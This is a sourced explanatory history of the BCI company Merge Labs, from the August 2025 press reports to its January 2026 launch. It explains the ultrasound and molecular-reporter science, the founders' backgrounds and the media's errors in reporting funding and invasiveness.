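# How Merge Labs was founded, from the first press reports in August 2025 to its launch in January 2026

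## The idea, the technology and the people before August 2025

Merge Labs is a research company in the San Francisco Bay Area that plans to build brain-computer interfaces. Its six co-founders include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The Financial Times revealed the plan in August 2025, and the company launched publicly on 15 January 2026.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, or sends signals into it, so that a person and a computer can exchange information directly. A BCI that reads signals needs a sensor, which detects some physical trace of neural activity, and a decoder, which is software that has learned from examples which patterns in that trace go with which intention. The decoder turns each new pattern into a command, so a paralysed person can move a cursor by trying to move a hand. An interface's bandwidth is the amount of information it carries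 per second.

### Why electrodes reach only nearby neurons

The best-known BCI company, Elon Musk's Neuralink, uses implanted electrodes that record the electrical activity of nearby neurons. When a neuron fires, it produces a brief voltage spike in the surrounding tissue, and the spike fades quickly with distance.

In *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (2013), Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues calculated how far away an electrode can detect a neuron's spikes. Right beside the cell, a spike measures between 0.1 and 1 millivolt. It shrinks to about 37 percent of its size with every further 28 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), a rate measured in salamander retina and cat cortex. Background noise is 10 to 20 microvolts, so even the strongest spikes exceed it by a factor of less than 100. The detection limit is therefore 28 × ln(100), or about 130 micrometres, where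 the spike sinks to the level of the noise. Recordings with silicon probes agree with this estimate, showing few detectable neurons beyond 100 micrometres and none beyond 160. An electrode with ten times the signal-to-noise ratio would reach only about 190 micrometres.

The remaining option is to add electrodes. Marblestone and colleagues estimated that a mouse brain, with its 75 million neurons, would need about 130,000 electrodes if software could assign every spike to the right cell. If each electrode could tell only about ten cells apart, which was optimistic in 2013, it would need 7.5 million. The second figure depends on software and is probably out of date, but the fading of the spike is a property of brain tissue. A human brain has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain.

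Surgery also limits brain implants. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, the journalist Ashlee Vance's launch-day article on Merge Labs, surgeons usually place an implant in only one area: the motor cortex for moving a cursor, or the speech centre for restoring speech. Electrodes work best right against the neurons, but the deeper they go, the more they risk damaging tissue, and scarring weakens their signal over time. Mikhail Shapiro, a professor of chemical and medical engineering at Caltech who later co-founded Merge Labs, co-authored the 2013 calculation.

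### The merge in Altman's essays

Altman's interest in BCIs is part of an older and looser idea, that humans and machines will merge. *The Merge*, an essay dated 7 December 2017 on his blog, begins with a favourite topic in Silicon Valley, the year in which this will happen. "Most guesses seem to be between 2025 and 2075," Altman wrote. He himself predicted only that the merge would probably come "sooner than most people think".

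Altman used the word "merge" broadly in the essay. It could mean that people plug electrodes into their brains, or that they "all just become really close friends with a chatbot". He argued that the merge had started a few years earlier, since phones already directed what people did and social media feeds determined how they felt, and people kept improving the algorithms behind them. He expected the change to be gradual, and suggested that this was one reason people had stopped talking of a "singularity", which implies a single moment.

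Altman calls this a best case because he takes it as given that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first, and that genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will arrive too. He argues that if two species both want to be dominant and only one can be, they will come into conflict. In his view, humans can then either serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to a larger one) and fade away, or join the machines in one team whose members care about each other's well-being.

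Altman's argument depends on treating AI as a rival species with wants of its own. It also assumes, without saying so, that connecting people to machines would give the two sides common aims. His examples of the merge so far do not support that assumption, because most are cases of software steering its users. The essay is limited but solid evidence about Merge Labs. It shows that Altman publicly favoured some kind of merge, and expected brain-machine interfaces, eight years before the company's launch, but it does not mention ultrasound or any company that builds such interfaces.

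Altman returned to the subject in *The Gentle Singularity* on 10 June 2025, two months before the Financial Times report. Most of the essay concerns AI and the economy. In a passage on what people may have discovered by 2035, he imagines that a breakthrough in materials science might lead to "true high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces the next year", and adds that some people will probably decide to "plug in". A few lines later he writes that "the merge happens slowly". He uses BCIs as an example of how fast science might move, and qualifies the example with "maybe". If Vance's later account is right, Altman had by then known one of his future co-founders for about nine months, which he did not mention in the essay.

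### Reading activity from blood flow

Functional ultrasound, the method Merge Labs began with, avoids the short reach of electrodes by measuring blood volume instead of voltage. Neurons that become more active need more oxygen, and over the next seconds the small vessels around them carry more blood. A probe sends rapid pulses of ultrasound into the tissue, and red blood cells scatter a little of each pulse back. Because these cells move while the tissue around them stays nearly still, software can separate their echoes from those of the tissue. The strength of the blood's echo shows how much blood each point contains. If it rises from one image to the next, neurons at that point have probably become more active.

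*Decoding motor plans using a closed-loop ultrasonic brain–machine interface* (Griggs, Norman and colleagues, 2023) describes how two rhesus monkeys used the method to control a task with their brain activity. Sumner Norman and Shapiro, who would later co-found Merge Labs, both worked on the paper. The team first removed a piece of skull over the left posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps plan eye and arm movements. In each of 24 sessions, they rested a small 15.6-megahertz probe on the dura, the membrane that covers the brain, without piercing it. The probe produced two images a second of a slice 12.8 millimetres wide, 16 millimetres deep and about 0.4 millimetres thick, at a resolution of 100 micrometres.

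A monkey looked at a dot in the centre of a screen while a target flashed to one side. It had to remember the target's position, wait, and then move its eyes there for a reward. After 100 successful trials, the researchers switched to what they call closed-loop control. The monkey now kept its eyes on the centre, and the decoder predicted the direction of the planned eye movement from the last three images of the waiting period. If the prediction matched the target, the monkey got its reward and the software added the trial to the decoder's training data. In some sessions, but not all, the team pretrained the decoder on images from an earlier day, after aligning the old and new pictures of the blood vessels.

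The eye movement results below are averages across sessions. For eight directions, the measure is the average angle between the predicted and true directions, which would be 90 degrees with random guessing.

| Task and training data | Monkey P | Monkey L | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two directions, same session only | 75% correct | 62% correct | 50% |
| Two directions, pretrained | 80% correct | 67% correct | 50% |
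| Eight directions, same session only | 45° error | 75° error | 90° |
| Eight directions, pretrained | 38° error | 71° error | 90° |

Pretraining mainly saved time. With two directions, monkey P's decoder needed about 40 trials without pretraining, and about 9 with it, to do reliably better than chance. In one eight-direction session, a decoder pretrained on 42-day-old data was right 45 percent of the time, against 12.5 percent by chance. This stability is an advantage over implanted electrodes, whose decoders researchers typically have to retrain every day. The method also reaches deeper. The most informative spots lay 5 to 9 millimetres below the surface of the brain, out of range of the usual electrode arrays.

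The experiment's bandwidth was modest. The monkeys made one choice among eight directions per trial, which carries at most three bits, and monkey L's decoder was not much more accurate than guessing. Griggs and colleagues compare the performance to that of EEG, which reads the brain through electrodes on the scalp and needs no surgery. They cite implanted electrodes that had already decoded up to 62 words per minute. Their system ran about 800 milliseconds behind the brain. Faster equipment can shorten that delay but not eliminate it, because the blood takes seconds to respond to brain activity.

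The skull severely weakens ultrasound. *Innovation focus in 2023*, a commentary on that year's research, calls the monkey interface "non-implanted" and names the loss of signal through intact bone as the problem to solve before human use. The interface was non-implanted in the sense that the device stayed out of the brain, which lowers the risk of infection and tissue damage, but the monkeys had an opening in the skull of about 24 by 24 millimetres. Griggs and colleagues think a future probe could fit into a single burr hole, the 14-millimetre opening that neurosurgeons make routinely, though this would still require surgery.

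### A signal from the cells themselves

Blood volume is a slow and indirect measure of what neurons do. Shapiro's laboratory has worked for more than a decade on an alternative, the molecular reporter, which is a protein put into cells to make their activity visible to ultrasound. The work started from the gas vesicle, a hollow protein shell about 100 nanometres across that certain microbes make to float. Jin and Shapiro explain in their part of the 2026 overview *Protein engineering* that the shell keeps water out and lets gas in, and that the gas returns a strong echo because it is lighter and easier to compress than the tissue around it. Because the vesicle consists entirely of protein, a cell can build its own once it has the genes.

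A vesicle inside a neuron can mark the neuron's location, but to report activity, its echo has to change when the neuron fires. The laboratory uses calcium to trigger this change because calcium flows into a neuron as it fires. A protein called GvpC normally stiffens the outside of the vesicle's shell. The researchers redesigned it to change shape when calcium is present, which makes the shell flexible enough to buckle under the pressure of the sound wave. The buckling distorts the echo, and software can tell it apart from that of ordinary tissue. *Recent Advances in the Study of Gas Vesicle Proteins* describes the same buckling in a related sensor, where an enzyme softens the shell by cutting GvpC in two. Jin and colleagues published the calcium version in 2023. According to *Therapeutic ultrasound*, a review of ultrasound in brain disorders, its signal increased 4.7-fold with calcium in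 the test tube, and in mammalian cells the contrast exceeded 170 percent.

Much biological work remains before these results could lead to a working BCI. A cell needs more than eight genes to assemble a vesicle, which is a lot to deliver, and Jin and Shapiro list the burden on the cell and possible immune reactions among the open problems. Vance presumes that gene therapy would carry the genes into the brain, and points out that no existing therapy spreads widely enough there. Making enough of one for an adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. The laboratory is also still adding to its set of sensors. *Ultrasonic Reporter of Kinase Activity* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced one for an enzyme involved in cell signalling.

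Reporters would not remove the limit on resolution either. In tissue, sound at 15.6 megahertz has a wavelength of about 100 micrometres, which matches the resolution in the monkey experiment. If neurons were as dense as in mouse cortex, each image point of that slice would cover more than 300 of them. Marblestone and colleagues estimated that imaging single cells would take about 100 megahertz, but brain tissue and bone might absorb too much of the sound at that frequency. A reporter could therefore make the signal faster and more direct, but the signal would probably still come from groups of neurons.

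### How the founders met

The scientific side of Merge Labs grew out of this Caltech work. According to Convergent Research's profile *Sumner Norman*, Norman co-founded Forest Neurotech in 2023 based on his research at Caltech. Convergent Research announced on Business Wire that his co-founders were Tyson Aflalo and Will Biederman. Norman became chief executive, Aflalo chief science officer and Biederman chief technology officer.

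Forest was a focused research organization, a temporary nonprofit set up like a startup to solve one scientific bottleneck. Donors often fund such organizations, whose results are meant to be a public good. According to MIT, Adam Marblestone, lead author of the 2013 paper on neural recording, had co-founded Convergent Research in 2021 to launch them. Convergent Research promised that Forest would share its tools and discoveries with other scientists.

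Forest left Convergent's incubator in October 2023. At the same time, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal, it announced a five-year co-development partnership with Butterfly Network, which makes chip-based ultrasound devices. The newspaper also reports that Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave Forest $14 million. The chips mattered because a BCI for people needs a far smaller machine than a laboratory scanner. *‘The pieces are finally in place’* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a letter in which Biederman says he led Forest's work on a miniature device for imaging the human brain. He did not become a founder of Merge Labs, and in 2026 he started a competitor, Bridge Neurotech, which also uses ultrasound and will license Butterfly's chips.

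The other three founders, Altman, Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig, knew each other through Tools for Humanity, the company behind World, a project to verify people's identity worldwide. Blania runs World and Altman has been its main backer. Blania told Vance that he became interested in BCIs while thinking with Altman and others about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most fields, and how soon it might arrive. He reasoned that if such systems were coming, people would need a way to use them to become more creative and understand more. He came to see a device for this as "equally important as AGI itself because it makes this technology meaningful to us". Blania's stated motive of widening human experience differs from the one in Altman's 2017 essay, which was to avoid a conflict between species.

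The three men then consulted neuroscientists and BCI specialists. Blania told Vance that they came away convinced no existing approach was on course to produce the kind of device they wanted. Vance's article does not name the experts or date the meetings, so outsiders cannot check how widely the founders consulted or whether they had already settled on ultrasound.

At Forest, meanwhile, Norman had begun to think about a startup that could take the technology further than a nonprofit research group would. Around September 2024 Vance introduced him to Altman, knowing that both were interested in the future of BCIs. Vance recalls that Altman had already been talking about a secret search for a new kind of external BCI, and had done so for at least three years before the launch, or since about the beginning of 2023.

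Nearly all of this history of the two groups comes from Vance's Core Memory article, which he published only on the day of the launch. Vance had made the introduction, recorded a podcast with Norman, and had exclusive access to the founders. He is therefore a first-hand witness to the contact of September 2024, but also a participant with some stake in how the story reads. He met all the co-founders for the article except Altman, so his account of Altman's part comes from Blania and from his own earlier conversations with Altman. The link between Norman and Shapiro is better documented, since both names appear on the 2023 monkey paper. Vance gives no date for the founding and writes only that the laboratory had been forming "in semi-secrecy over the past few months".

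## What was reported and confirmed between August and December 2025

The Financial Times broke the news of Merge Labs on 12 August 2025, reporting that Altman was preparing to co-found it. Ars Technica reprinted the article the next day. Altman spoke briefly about the venture on the record on 14 August, but most of the information made public before the January launch came from anonymous sources.

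### The first reports

Three people with direct knowledge of the plans told the Financial Times that Merge Labs hoped to raise $250 million in a funding round that would value the company at $850 million. They expected much of the money to come from OpenAI's ventures team. They said Altman would found the company with Alex Blania but would have no part in its daily work. Engadget's *OpenAI and Sam Altman are reportedly creating a startup rival* cites the same three people as saying that he would not invest his own money. OpenAI did not comment.

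That day, The Information reported early talks over the same two sums, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI mulls investing in brain implant startup to rival Musk's Neuralink* (2025). The matching figures make a simple mistake about the numbers unlikely, but the reports may not be independent confirmation because both newsrooms may have spoken to the same people.

TechCrunch's source said that the talks were at an early stage, that OpenAI had not yet committed, and that the terms could still change. TMTPOST's *Sam Altman's New Startup to Compete With Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2025) repeated the warning a day later, but attributed it to "sources" rather than to a single source. The figures reported on 12 August were therefore what the parties hoped to agree on, not the terms of a deal.

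Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Reportedly Launch Rival Brain-Chip Startup to Compete With Musk’s Neuralink* reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to its reporter, and Gadget Review's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Brain Interface Startup To Challenge Musk* reported that the company declined to comment. Neither outlet reported a denial.

### The rivalry with Neuralink

Nearly every outlet presented Merge Labs as a challenge to Elon Musk. Musk and Altman had co-founded OpenAI in 2015. Musk left in 2018, started the competing company xAI in 2023, and sued to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit business. In the week of the report, he and Altman were quarrelling on X about OpenAI's relationship with Apple. Musk responded to the news about Merge Labs with an eye-roll emoji, according to The Independent's *OpenAI eyes brain implant startup to take on Elon Musk’s Neuralink*. Few of these stories mentioned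 that Altman had earlier invested in Neuralink himself.

Neuralink was far ahead of Merge Labs as a business. It was founded in 2016 and had put its first implant into a patient in January 2024. Earlier in 2025 it had raised $650 million at a valuation of $9 billion, more than ten times the valuation Merge Labs was seeking. Merge Labs had not yet announced its existence. Engadget also listed Precision Neuroscience and Synchron among Merge Labs' future competitors.

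The comparison also led writers to guess at the technology. Gizmodo's reporter wrote that BCIs work by implanting tiny electrodes in or near the brain, and that Altman was betting on AI to give "his chips" an advantage. The three people who spoke to the Financial Times had described the company much less specifically, as one that would use AI in a brain-computer interface. A report of a quite different technology appeared only three days later, but headline writers still used the phrase "brain chip".

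### Altman's remarks at the press dinner

On Thursday 14 August, Altman answered questions from ten reporters at Dalida, a restaurant in San Francisco. OpenAI had arranged the dinner a week after the troubled launch of its model GPT-5, and topics included the launch, spending on data centres, Google's Chrome browser and a possible public offering of OpenAI's shares. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, the head of ChatGPT and members of the communications team sat with Altman, and everything up to dessert was on the record. His few sentences about brain-computer interfaces therefore count as the first official statement about the venture.

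Bloomberg's reporters recorded the most informative exchange. Asked about a BCI venture, Altman replied, "We have not done that deal yet," adding, "I would like us to." He was speaking at an OpenAI event beside its executives, so "us" most likely meant OpenAI. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Brain Chip Venture Is Mulling Gene Therapy Approach* reproduces the exchange.

Axios' *Sam Altman*, an account of the same dinner, describes Altman as interested in starting a company like Neuralink. He said it would probably be separate from OpenAI and that its structure was not final. He called neural interfaces "a cool idea". The other account emphasizes a deal OpenAI would make, while Axios emphasizes a company Altman would start. The two are compatible if the Financial Times was right that Altman would be a founder and OpenAI an investor.

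The journalist Alex Heath, who was also at the table, recorded what kind of device Altman had in mind. According to Heath's later article in Sources, *Altman taps leading researcher for BCI startup Merge Labs*, Altman ruled out attaching anything to his brain that would kill neurons. The same sentence makes a comparison with Neuralink, but outside the quotation marks, so it is unclear whether Altman named the company. Altman went on, "Maybe I want read-only. That seems like a reasonable thing." A read-only interface would take signals from the brain and send none back.

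Heath and Axios both quote Altman as wanting "to be able to think something and have ChatGPT respond to it", and Bloomberg paraphrased the remark. Their agreement is some evidence that the quotation is accurate, which matters because the restaurant was loud. Platformer's writer found that a phone had missed parts of the conversation and relied on handwritten notes instead. The remark about a read-only device comes from Heath's account and later articles that repeat it.

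Altman had now confirmed that he wanted a BCI company, that he wanted OpenAI to make a deal with it, and that there was no deal yet. None of these accounts reports him confirming the $250 million, the valuation, Blania's part or a technical plan. When he said "Maybe I want read-only", he was describing his own preference in reply to a question over dinner, not specifying a product.

### How a planned deal became a finished one

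Some outlets had already reported more than the evidence supported. On the day of the dinner, the first key point in TBPN Digest's *OpenAI and Sam Altman back Merge Labs, a Neuralink rival* (2025) was that OpenAI and Altman "invest $250 million". The digest cited the Financial Times, whose sources had said that the company was still seeking funding and that Altman would not invest. That evening, Altman said the deal was not done.

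Later articles changed the claims about money as they repeated them. The sources had said that "much" of the capital would come from OpenAI's venture arm. In *Altman backs Merge Labs to take on Musk's Neuralink*, Gao and Wang wrote that up to $250 million, possibly the whole round, would probably come from it. They kept the warning that talks were at an early stage and the point that Altman would not invest. The Independent reported that OpenAI planned to lead the round, and one of its picture captions said that Altman planned to invest, citing reports that said he would not.

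The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* also misreported the valuation, saying that the company had "already reached" a figure it was only asking for. Neurotech Reports, an industry newsletter, made the same mistake about the funding when it wrote that the startup had "made a big splash" with a $250 million investment from OpenAI and Altman. By the newsletter's own account, Merge Labs had no website at the time and nobody had identified its technical staff.

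These writers mostly introduced the error by shortening. Headlines cut "is in talks to raise" to "raises", and the next writer started from the headline. This can seriously mislead anyone trying to date the investment. A search for August 2025 turns up articles that treat it as complete, but OpenAI announced only five months later, in *Investing in Merge Labs*, that it was taking part in the seed round, the company's first substantial sale of shares. The number of such articles doesn't make them more reliable, because they rely on the same few unnamed people.

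A table in Gadget Review marked Neuralink's $650 million as unconfirmed, along with the Merge Labs figures, though other outlets reported that Neuralink had already raised the money. Gao and Wang dated Neuralink's seventh implant to June 2024, only five months after its first. They also dated Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity* to that month, a year too early. The Independent presented the range of 2025 to 2075 as Altman's own estimate for the merge, but in 2017 he had reported it as other people's guesses. Where a retelling differs from the original report, the original is usually more reliable.

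### Bloomberg on gene therapy and an implanted device

The first report on the technology, Bloomberg Law's *Sam Altman Brain Chip Venture Is Mulling Gene Therapy Approach* (2025), came on 15 August. It cites people familiar with the plans who were not authorized to discuss them publicly. They said the company was considering gene therapy to modify brain cells. An ultrasound device implanted in the head would then detect activity in the modified cells and could also modulate it. Bloomberg was cautious about the name, writing only that people had referred to the company as Merge Labs.

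The sources said that this was one of a handful of ideas the company was exploring, and that the venture was at an early stage and could change a great deal. Some thought that combining ultrasound with gene therapy might take years. Bloomberg connected the plan with sonogenetics, the study of how to genetically alter cells to respond to ultrasound. Such cells would let a device send signals into the brain, whereas the molecular reporters from Shapiro's laboratory make cells visible to ultrasound so that a device can read them.

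The report is only partly consistent with Altman's remarks of the evening before. A device in the head need not have electrodes that push into brain tissue, so it could avoid killing neurons, which Altman objected to, and still require surgery. But modulating cells means writing to the brain, and Altman had said he might want an interface that only reads. The most likely explanation is that the company had not decided, which is what Bloomberg's sources said and what Altman's "maybe" suggests.

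OpenAI did not confirm the gene therapy plan in August, so the report relies on people close to the company who described a specific combination of methods. In October, a new name made their description more believable.

### Shapiro joins

In October, Heath reported in Sources that Altman had recruited Mikhail Shapiro. Shapiro's official title was unclear, but Heath's unnamed sources said that he would be part of the founding team and that the company had presented him to investors as a key leader. Two months after the first headlines about an investment, Merge Labs was still in talks with investors and expected to raise hundreds of millions of dollars from OpenAI and others. Heath could not reach Shapiro or a spokesperson for Altman and Blania.

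In the rest of the article, Heath inferred from Shapiro's research at Caltech that Merge Labs would take a much less invasive approach than Neuralink. Heath also thought that Shapiro's work on making cells visible to ultrasound backed up Bloomberg's report, and quoted a recent talk in which Shapiro said that it was "easier to introduce genes into cells" than to put electrodes into the brain. This is reasonable but indirect evidence. A company that hires the leading figure in a method probably means to use it, but Shapiro was explaining how one could build a brain-computer interface with sound waves and magnetic fields, and the passages Heath quotes do not mention Merge Labs.

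Heath also predicted that Altman would be chairman without a day-to-day role, reasoning that Altman already had this arrangement with Blania at Tools for Humanity. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* repeated the prediction as "Altman is expected to serve as chairman", without indicating that it was one journalist's expectation. Heath also expected the announcement "in the coming weeks", but it came on 15 January, at least eleven weeks later.

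Later coverage also gave Shapiro a larger role. Landymore wrote in Futurism's *Sam Altman Funding Biomedical Startup to Read Human Brain Using Sound Waves* that Altman had recruited Shapiro "to lead" the company, while Heath had described him as a key leader with no clear title.

Some writers now stopped describing the device as an implant. Buntz (2025), in *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*, was more careful than most about the company's status and still called the venture unannounced on 28 October. But Buntz concluded that Shapiro's recruitment and Altman's "read-only" remark together suggested a non-implanted device. Bloomberg's sources, who knew the plans, had described a device inside the head. Heath's report did not contradict them, because a method less invasive than Neuralink's may still involve surgery, as the openings in the monkeys' skulls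 had shown.

### The link to Forest Neurotech

On 19 December WIRED reported that Merge Labs was a spin-out from Forest Neurotech, a nonprofit with staff and several years of work on ultrasound. Earlier coverage had not identified such an organization, and Shapiro's involvement had suggested only a link to a university laboratory.

Forest's announcement on Business Wire names Norman and Aflalo as founders of Forest, and Core Memory listed both in January among the six co-founders of Merge Labs. "Spin-out" can mean that a parent organization holds shares in the new company or licenses technology to it, or only that some of its people left to start something new. The overlap in founders does not show which of these happened.

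The two organizations had also described different purposes. In its announcement, Forest described medical uses for its ultrasound technology, from reducing seizures to treating severe depression. The use Altman described to the reporters in August was having ChatGPT respond to a thought.

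## What Merge Labs and OpenAI announced on 15 January 2026

Merge Labs introduced itself on 15 January 2026, after five months of unofficial reporting, in a post on its website, *Introducing Merge Labs*. OpenAI published *Investing in Merge Labs* the same day, and Core Memory and Bloomberg ran interviews with founders. Bloomberg's story went out at 3:05 p.m. UTC, according to the time stamp on Bloomberg Law's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). Swetlitz reports in *Sam Altman’s Merge raises $367m to link brains and computers*, a reprint of the full story with the sum in Australian dollars, that Merge Labs and OpenAI declined to make Altman available for comment. The founders who explained the technology that day were Shapiro, Norman and Blania.

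### The company's case for a new kind of interface

Merge Labs says its mission is to bridge biological and artificial intelligence to "maximize human ability, agency ...". Chowdhry (2026) reports in *Merge Labs* that the company starts from the idea that human experience arises from billions of neurons. Existing interfaces reach only a tiny share of them, so Merge Labs argues that bandwidth and coverage of the brain must both grow by several orders of magnitude.

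The ultrasound image in the 2023 monkey experiment covered about 80 cubic millimetres. An adult human brain has a volume of roughly 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so covering all of it would take an increase of about 15,000 times, or four orders of magnitude. Implanted electrodes had already decoded up to 62 words per minute. A thousandfold increase would be 62,000 words per minute, far more than anyone can say, so the bandwidth target makes sense only for an interface that carries much more than language, such as images, movements or sensations.

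Merge Labs wants to do this with molecules instead of electrodes. The molecules would connect with neurons, and ultrasound would carry the information through the tissue, with no implants in the brain tissue itself. In principle, this would make it easier to reach more neurons. Electrodes require more hardware in the brain to do that, whereas a molecule that cells make themselves could be in millions of neurons without any change to the device. The main difficulty would then be getting the molecules into the neurons.

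The company planned to work over decades, serving patients first and the wider public later. Both interviews include the same order. Shapiro told Swetlitz that the founders were setting up a research lab because keeping the device out of the brain meant solving hard scientific and engineering problems. He said they could solve them faster by working on them "in a concerted, well-resourced way". When Vance visited, the lab still had only a couple dozen people at its Bay Area headquarters.

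Merge Labs also made promises about safety, privacy and sharing its results. Privacy matters more for this company than for most medical device makers because it wants to read far more of the brain than anyone does now, and eventually to do so in healthy people. In January it had no product that outsiders could check against these promises.

### OpenAI's reason for investing

OpenAI justified its investment by arguing that technology becomes more powerful and more useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want. A BCI, it said, would be the next step, "a natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI".

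It expects AI to speed up bioengineering, neuroscience and device design. It also expects the finished product to include an "AI operating system" that would interpret the user's intent, adapt to the individual and work reliably with "limited and noisy signals". This is the decoder's job in any BCI. Better software can get more out of a poor signal, but it can't recover brain activity that the sensor never picked up.

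The two companies will also collaborate on what OpenAI calls scientific foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. A scientific one trained on protein sequences, for example, might help researchers design new proteins. OpenAI did not specify which models it meant, who would own them, or whether they would be trained on recordings of people's brain activity.

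OpenAI's post repeats Merge Labs' mission almost word for word, but Merge Labs emphasizes human ability and experience, while OpenAI emphasizes giving instructions to a machine. Altman had described the same use over dinner in August.

The difference affects what kind of device would count as a success. To pass on a person's intentions, an interface only has to read from the brain, and it needs no more bandwidth than speech does. Implanted electrodes were already approaching that bandwidth, so for OpenAI's purpose Merge Labs could mainly add a device that healthy people would accept. Changing a person's experience would probably also require sending signals into the brain, and far more of them. Norman told Core Memory that the brain mediates all of our perception, "both input and output", and called it "the everything interface". Merge Labs told Swetlitz that it was too early to say what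 people could do with the extra bandwidth.

OpenAI also named the six co-founders. It described Shapiro, Aflalo and Norman as researchers who had pioneered new approaches to BCIs, and Blania, Herbig and Altman as technology entrepreneurs. It said Altman was taking part "in a personal capacity", that is, separately from his job at OpenAI.

### What the founders disclosed about the technology

The founders told Vance that their first line of research combines ultrasound with proteins that strengthen the signal from neurons. Their statement was the first on-the-record support for the central claim in Bloomberg's August report, that an ultrasound device would detect activity in modified brain cells.

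Shapiro compared the work with two standard neuroscience tools. Fluorescent proteins light up to show researchers what cells are doing, and optogenetics lets researchers control neurons with light. Both work poorly deep in the brain because tissue scatters light. Shapiro said his laboratory had been developing "the ultrasound analog of those things". On controlling neurons, he said only that ultrasound could "potentially" modulate brain activity and that other researchers were working on it.

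*OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'*, Il Sole 24 Ore's summary of a Nature article, explains how such modulation works. Several beams of ultrasound meet at one point, where the waves change the pressure around the neurons and so alter how often they fire. According to the summary, Merge Labs had hinted that it might combine focused ultrasound with sonogenetics, which Bloomberg had mentioned in August. Because ultrasound can reach several places at once, it might help with disorders that involve more than one brain area, such as tinnitus, depression, addiction and eating disorders.

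Norman made the strongest claim for ultrasound, telling Vance that it could show "huge swaths, if not the entire brain" at a resolution of a hundred micrometres. That coverage and that resolution are each plausible, but they are hard to achieve together. The monkey experiment reached that resolution with high-frequency sound, but its image was much shallower. Tissue absorbs high frequencies faster than low ones, so imaging many centimetres into a human brain requires lower frequencies, which normally give a coarser picture.

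The proteins are supposed to make up for another weakness, the lag of the blood-flow signal. Norman said that molecular reporters would let ultrasound detect what a cell is doing "with much higher fidelity than ultrasound by itself". In his view, the combination would join two kinds of interface that have so far been separate, those that cover the whole brain and those that are fast and specific.

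Il Sole 24 Ore goes further and concludes that the lag prevents the method from reading a patient's intentions in real time. That is too strong, because the monkeys' decoder detected movements that the animals were still planning. Its delay of just under a second would be tiresome in conversation and could be dangerous when controlling a wheelchair, but a person could still use such a system to choose from a menu. The newspaper also expects the technology to take decades to develop, as does the company.

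### Obstacles and the founders' answers

Vance was enthusiastic about the founders but wrote that most of the technologies did not yet exist in a form usable in a mainstream medical device, let alone a consumer one. The ultrasound hardware would have to become smaller and more powerful. If gene therapy were used to get the proteins into neurons, existing therapies would not spread widely enough and would be too expensive.

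These two problems with gene therapy make each other worse. A surgeon could inject a smaller dose into a single region, but the reporters would then work only there, and the company would lose the broad coverage that is its main argument for ultrasound. Covering the whole brain would take the largest dose, and Merge Labs eventually wants to sell to the public. An early device could avoid the problem by leaving out the proteins and measuring only blood flow, but its signal would be slower.

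The founders did not dispute the obstacles. Shapiro replied that the approach was "based on fundamental advances that happened only very recently", and that people on the team had made many of them. Blania said that there was "still a lot of scientific risk" and that the work would probably take many years. The founders were in effect asking investors and the public to judge the company by its scientists' record. Their answers were reasonable for people starting a research organization, but neither is evidence that gene therapy will become cheaper or spread further.

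Job advertisements offer some independent evidence of the company's work. Merge Labs' *Research Associate* describes a biology team that combines molecular engineering and synthetic biology with ultrasound. Built In Vancouver's *Merge Labs*, a recruitment page that lists 32 employees, includes openings for a specialist in growing neurons and a scientist to study how the immune system reacts to proteins. Jin and Shapiro had listed immune reactions among the open problems for gas vesicles. The company is evidently taking the protein half of its plan seriously, though the work in these two advertisements takes place in laboratory dishes and is far from use in patients.

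### Whether the interface is "non-invasive"

Much of the launch coverage described the technology as non-invasive. Chowdhry put the word in a headline, and Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Atlamn's Merge Labs* used it to distinguish the company from implant makers. Founded's *Merge Labs takes on the future of brain-computer fusion* was the most definite, reporting that the system would read the brain from outside the body, "avoiding surgery and implants altogether".

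The founders made a weaker claim. Shapiro told Core Memory that the device would be "much less invasive than existing technologies". He used the word "non-invasive" only for the long-term goal, a technology "non-invasive enough" and safe enough for as many people as possible. Swetlitz reports him as saying that the goal was not to implant the device in the brain, which still allows a device elsewhere inside the head.

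This matters because Vance wrote that the device might at first sit on the dura and "perhaps, one day" become external. The dura lies under the bone, so a surgeon would have to open the skull to put a device there. The wording is Vance's rather than a founder's, but he had just interviewed the founders, and Il Sole 24 Ore also places the sensors just below the skull.

The proteins are a second reason to avoid the label. Merge Labs would not tell Vance how the proteins would get into the brain. If it uses gene therapy, as he presumed, the treatment would alter a patient's neurons, perhaps permanently, even if the ultrasound device stayed outside the body. Before the launch, eWeek contrasted Merge Labs with companies that drill into the skull. A few lines later it quoted Shapiro on putting genes into cells, but did not count that as an intervention in the body.

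The label does fit the plans of Bridge Neurotech, the competitor founded by Forest's former technology chief, which intends to build a wearable device that reads the brain through the skull without surgery. Constantin reports that its first study was enrolling healthy adults in Redwood City, California, in October 2026, along with people who already have certain artificial skull implants. What Merge Labs has announced is accurately called "less invasive", the term the company uses in its own job advertisement.

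### Medicine or augmentation

Merge Labs has also been criticized for pursuing a Silicon Valley fantasy more than medicine. The criticism has some basis, since the company took its name from the idea that humans and machines will fuse, and OpenAI explained its investment without mentioning patients or any disease. But Vance reports that the company will begin with medical trials, and that much of the founders' earlier work at Forest dealt with mental health disorders.

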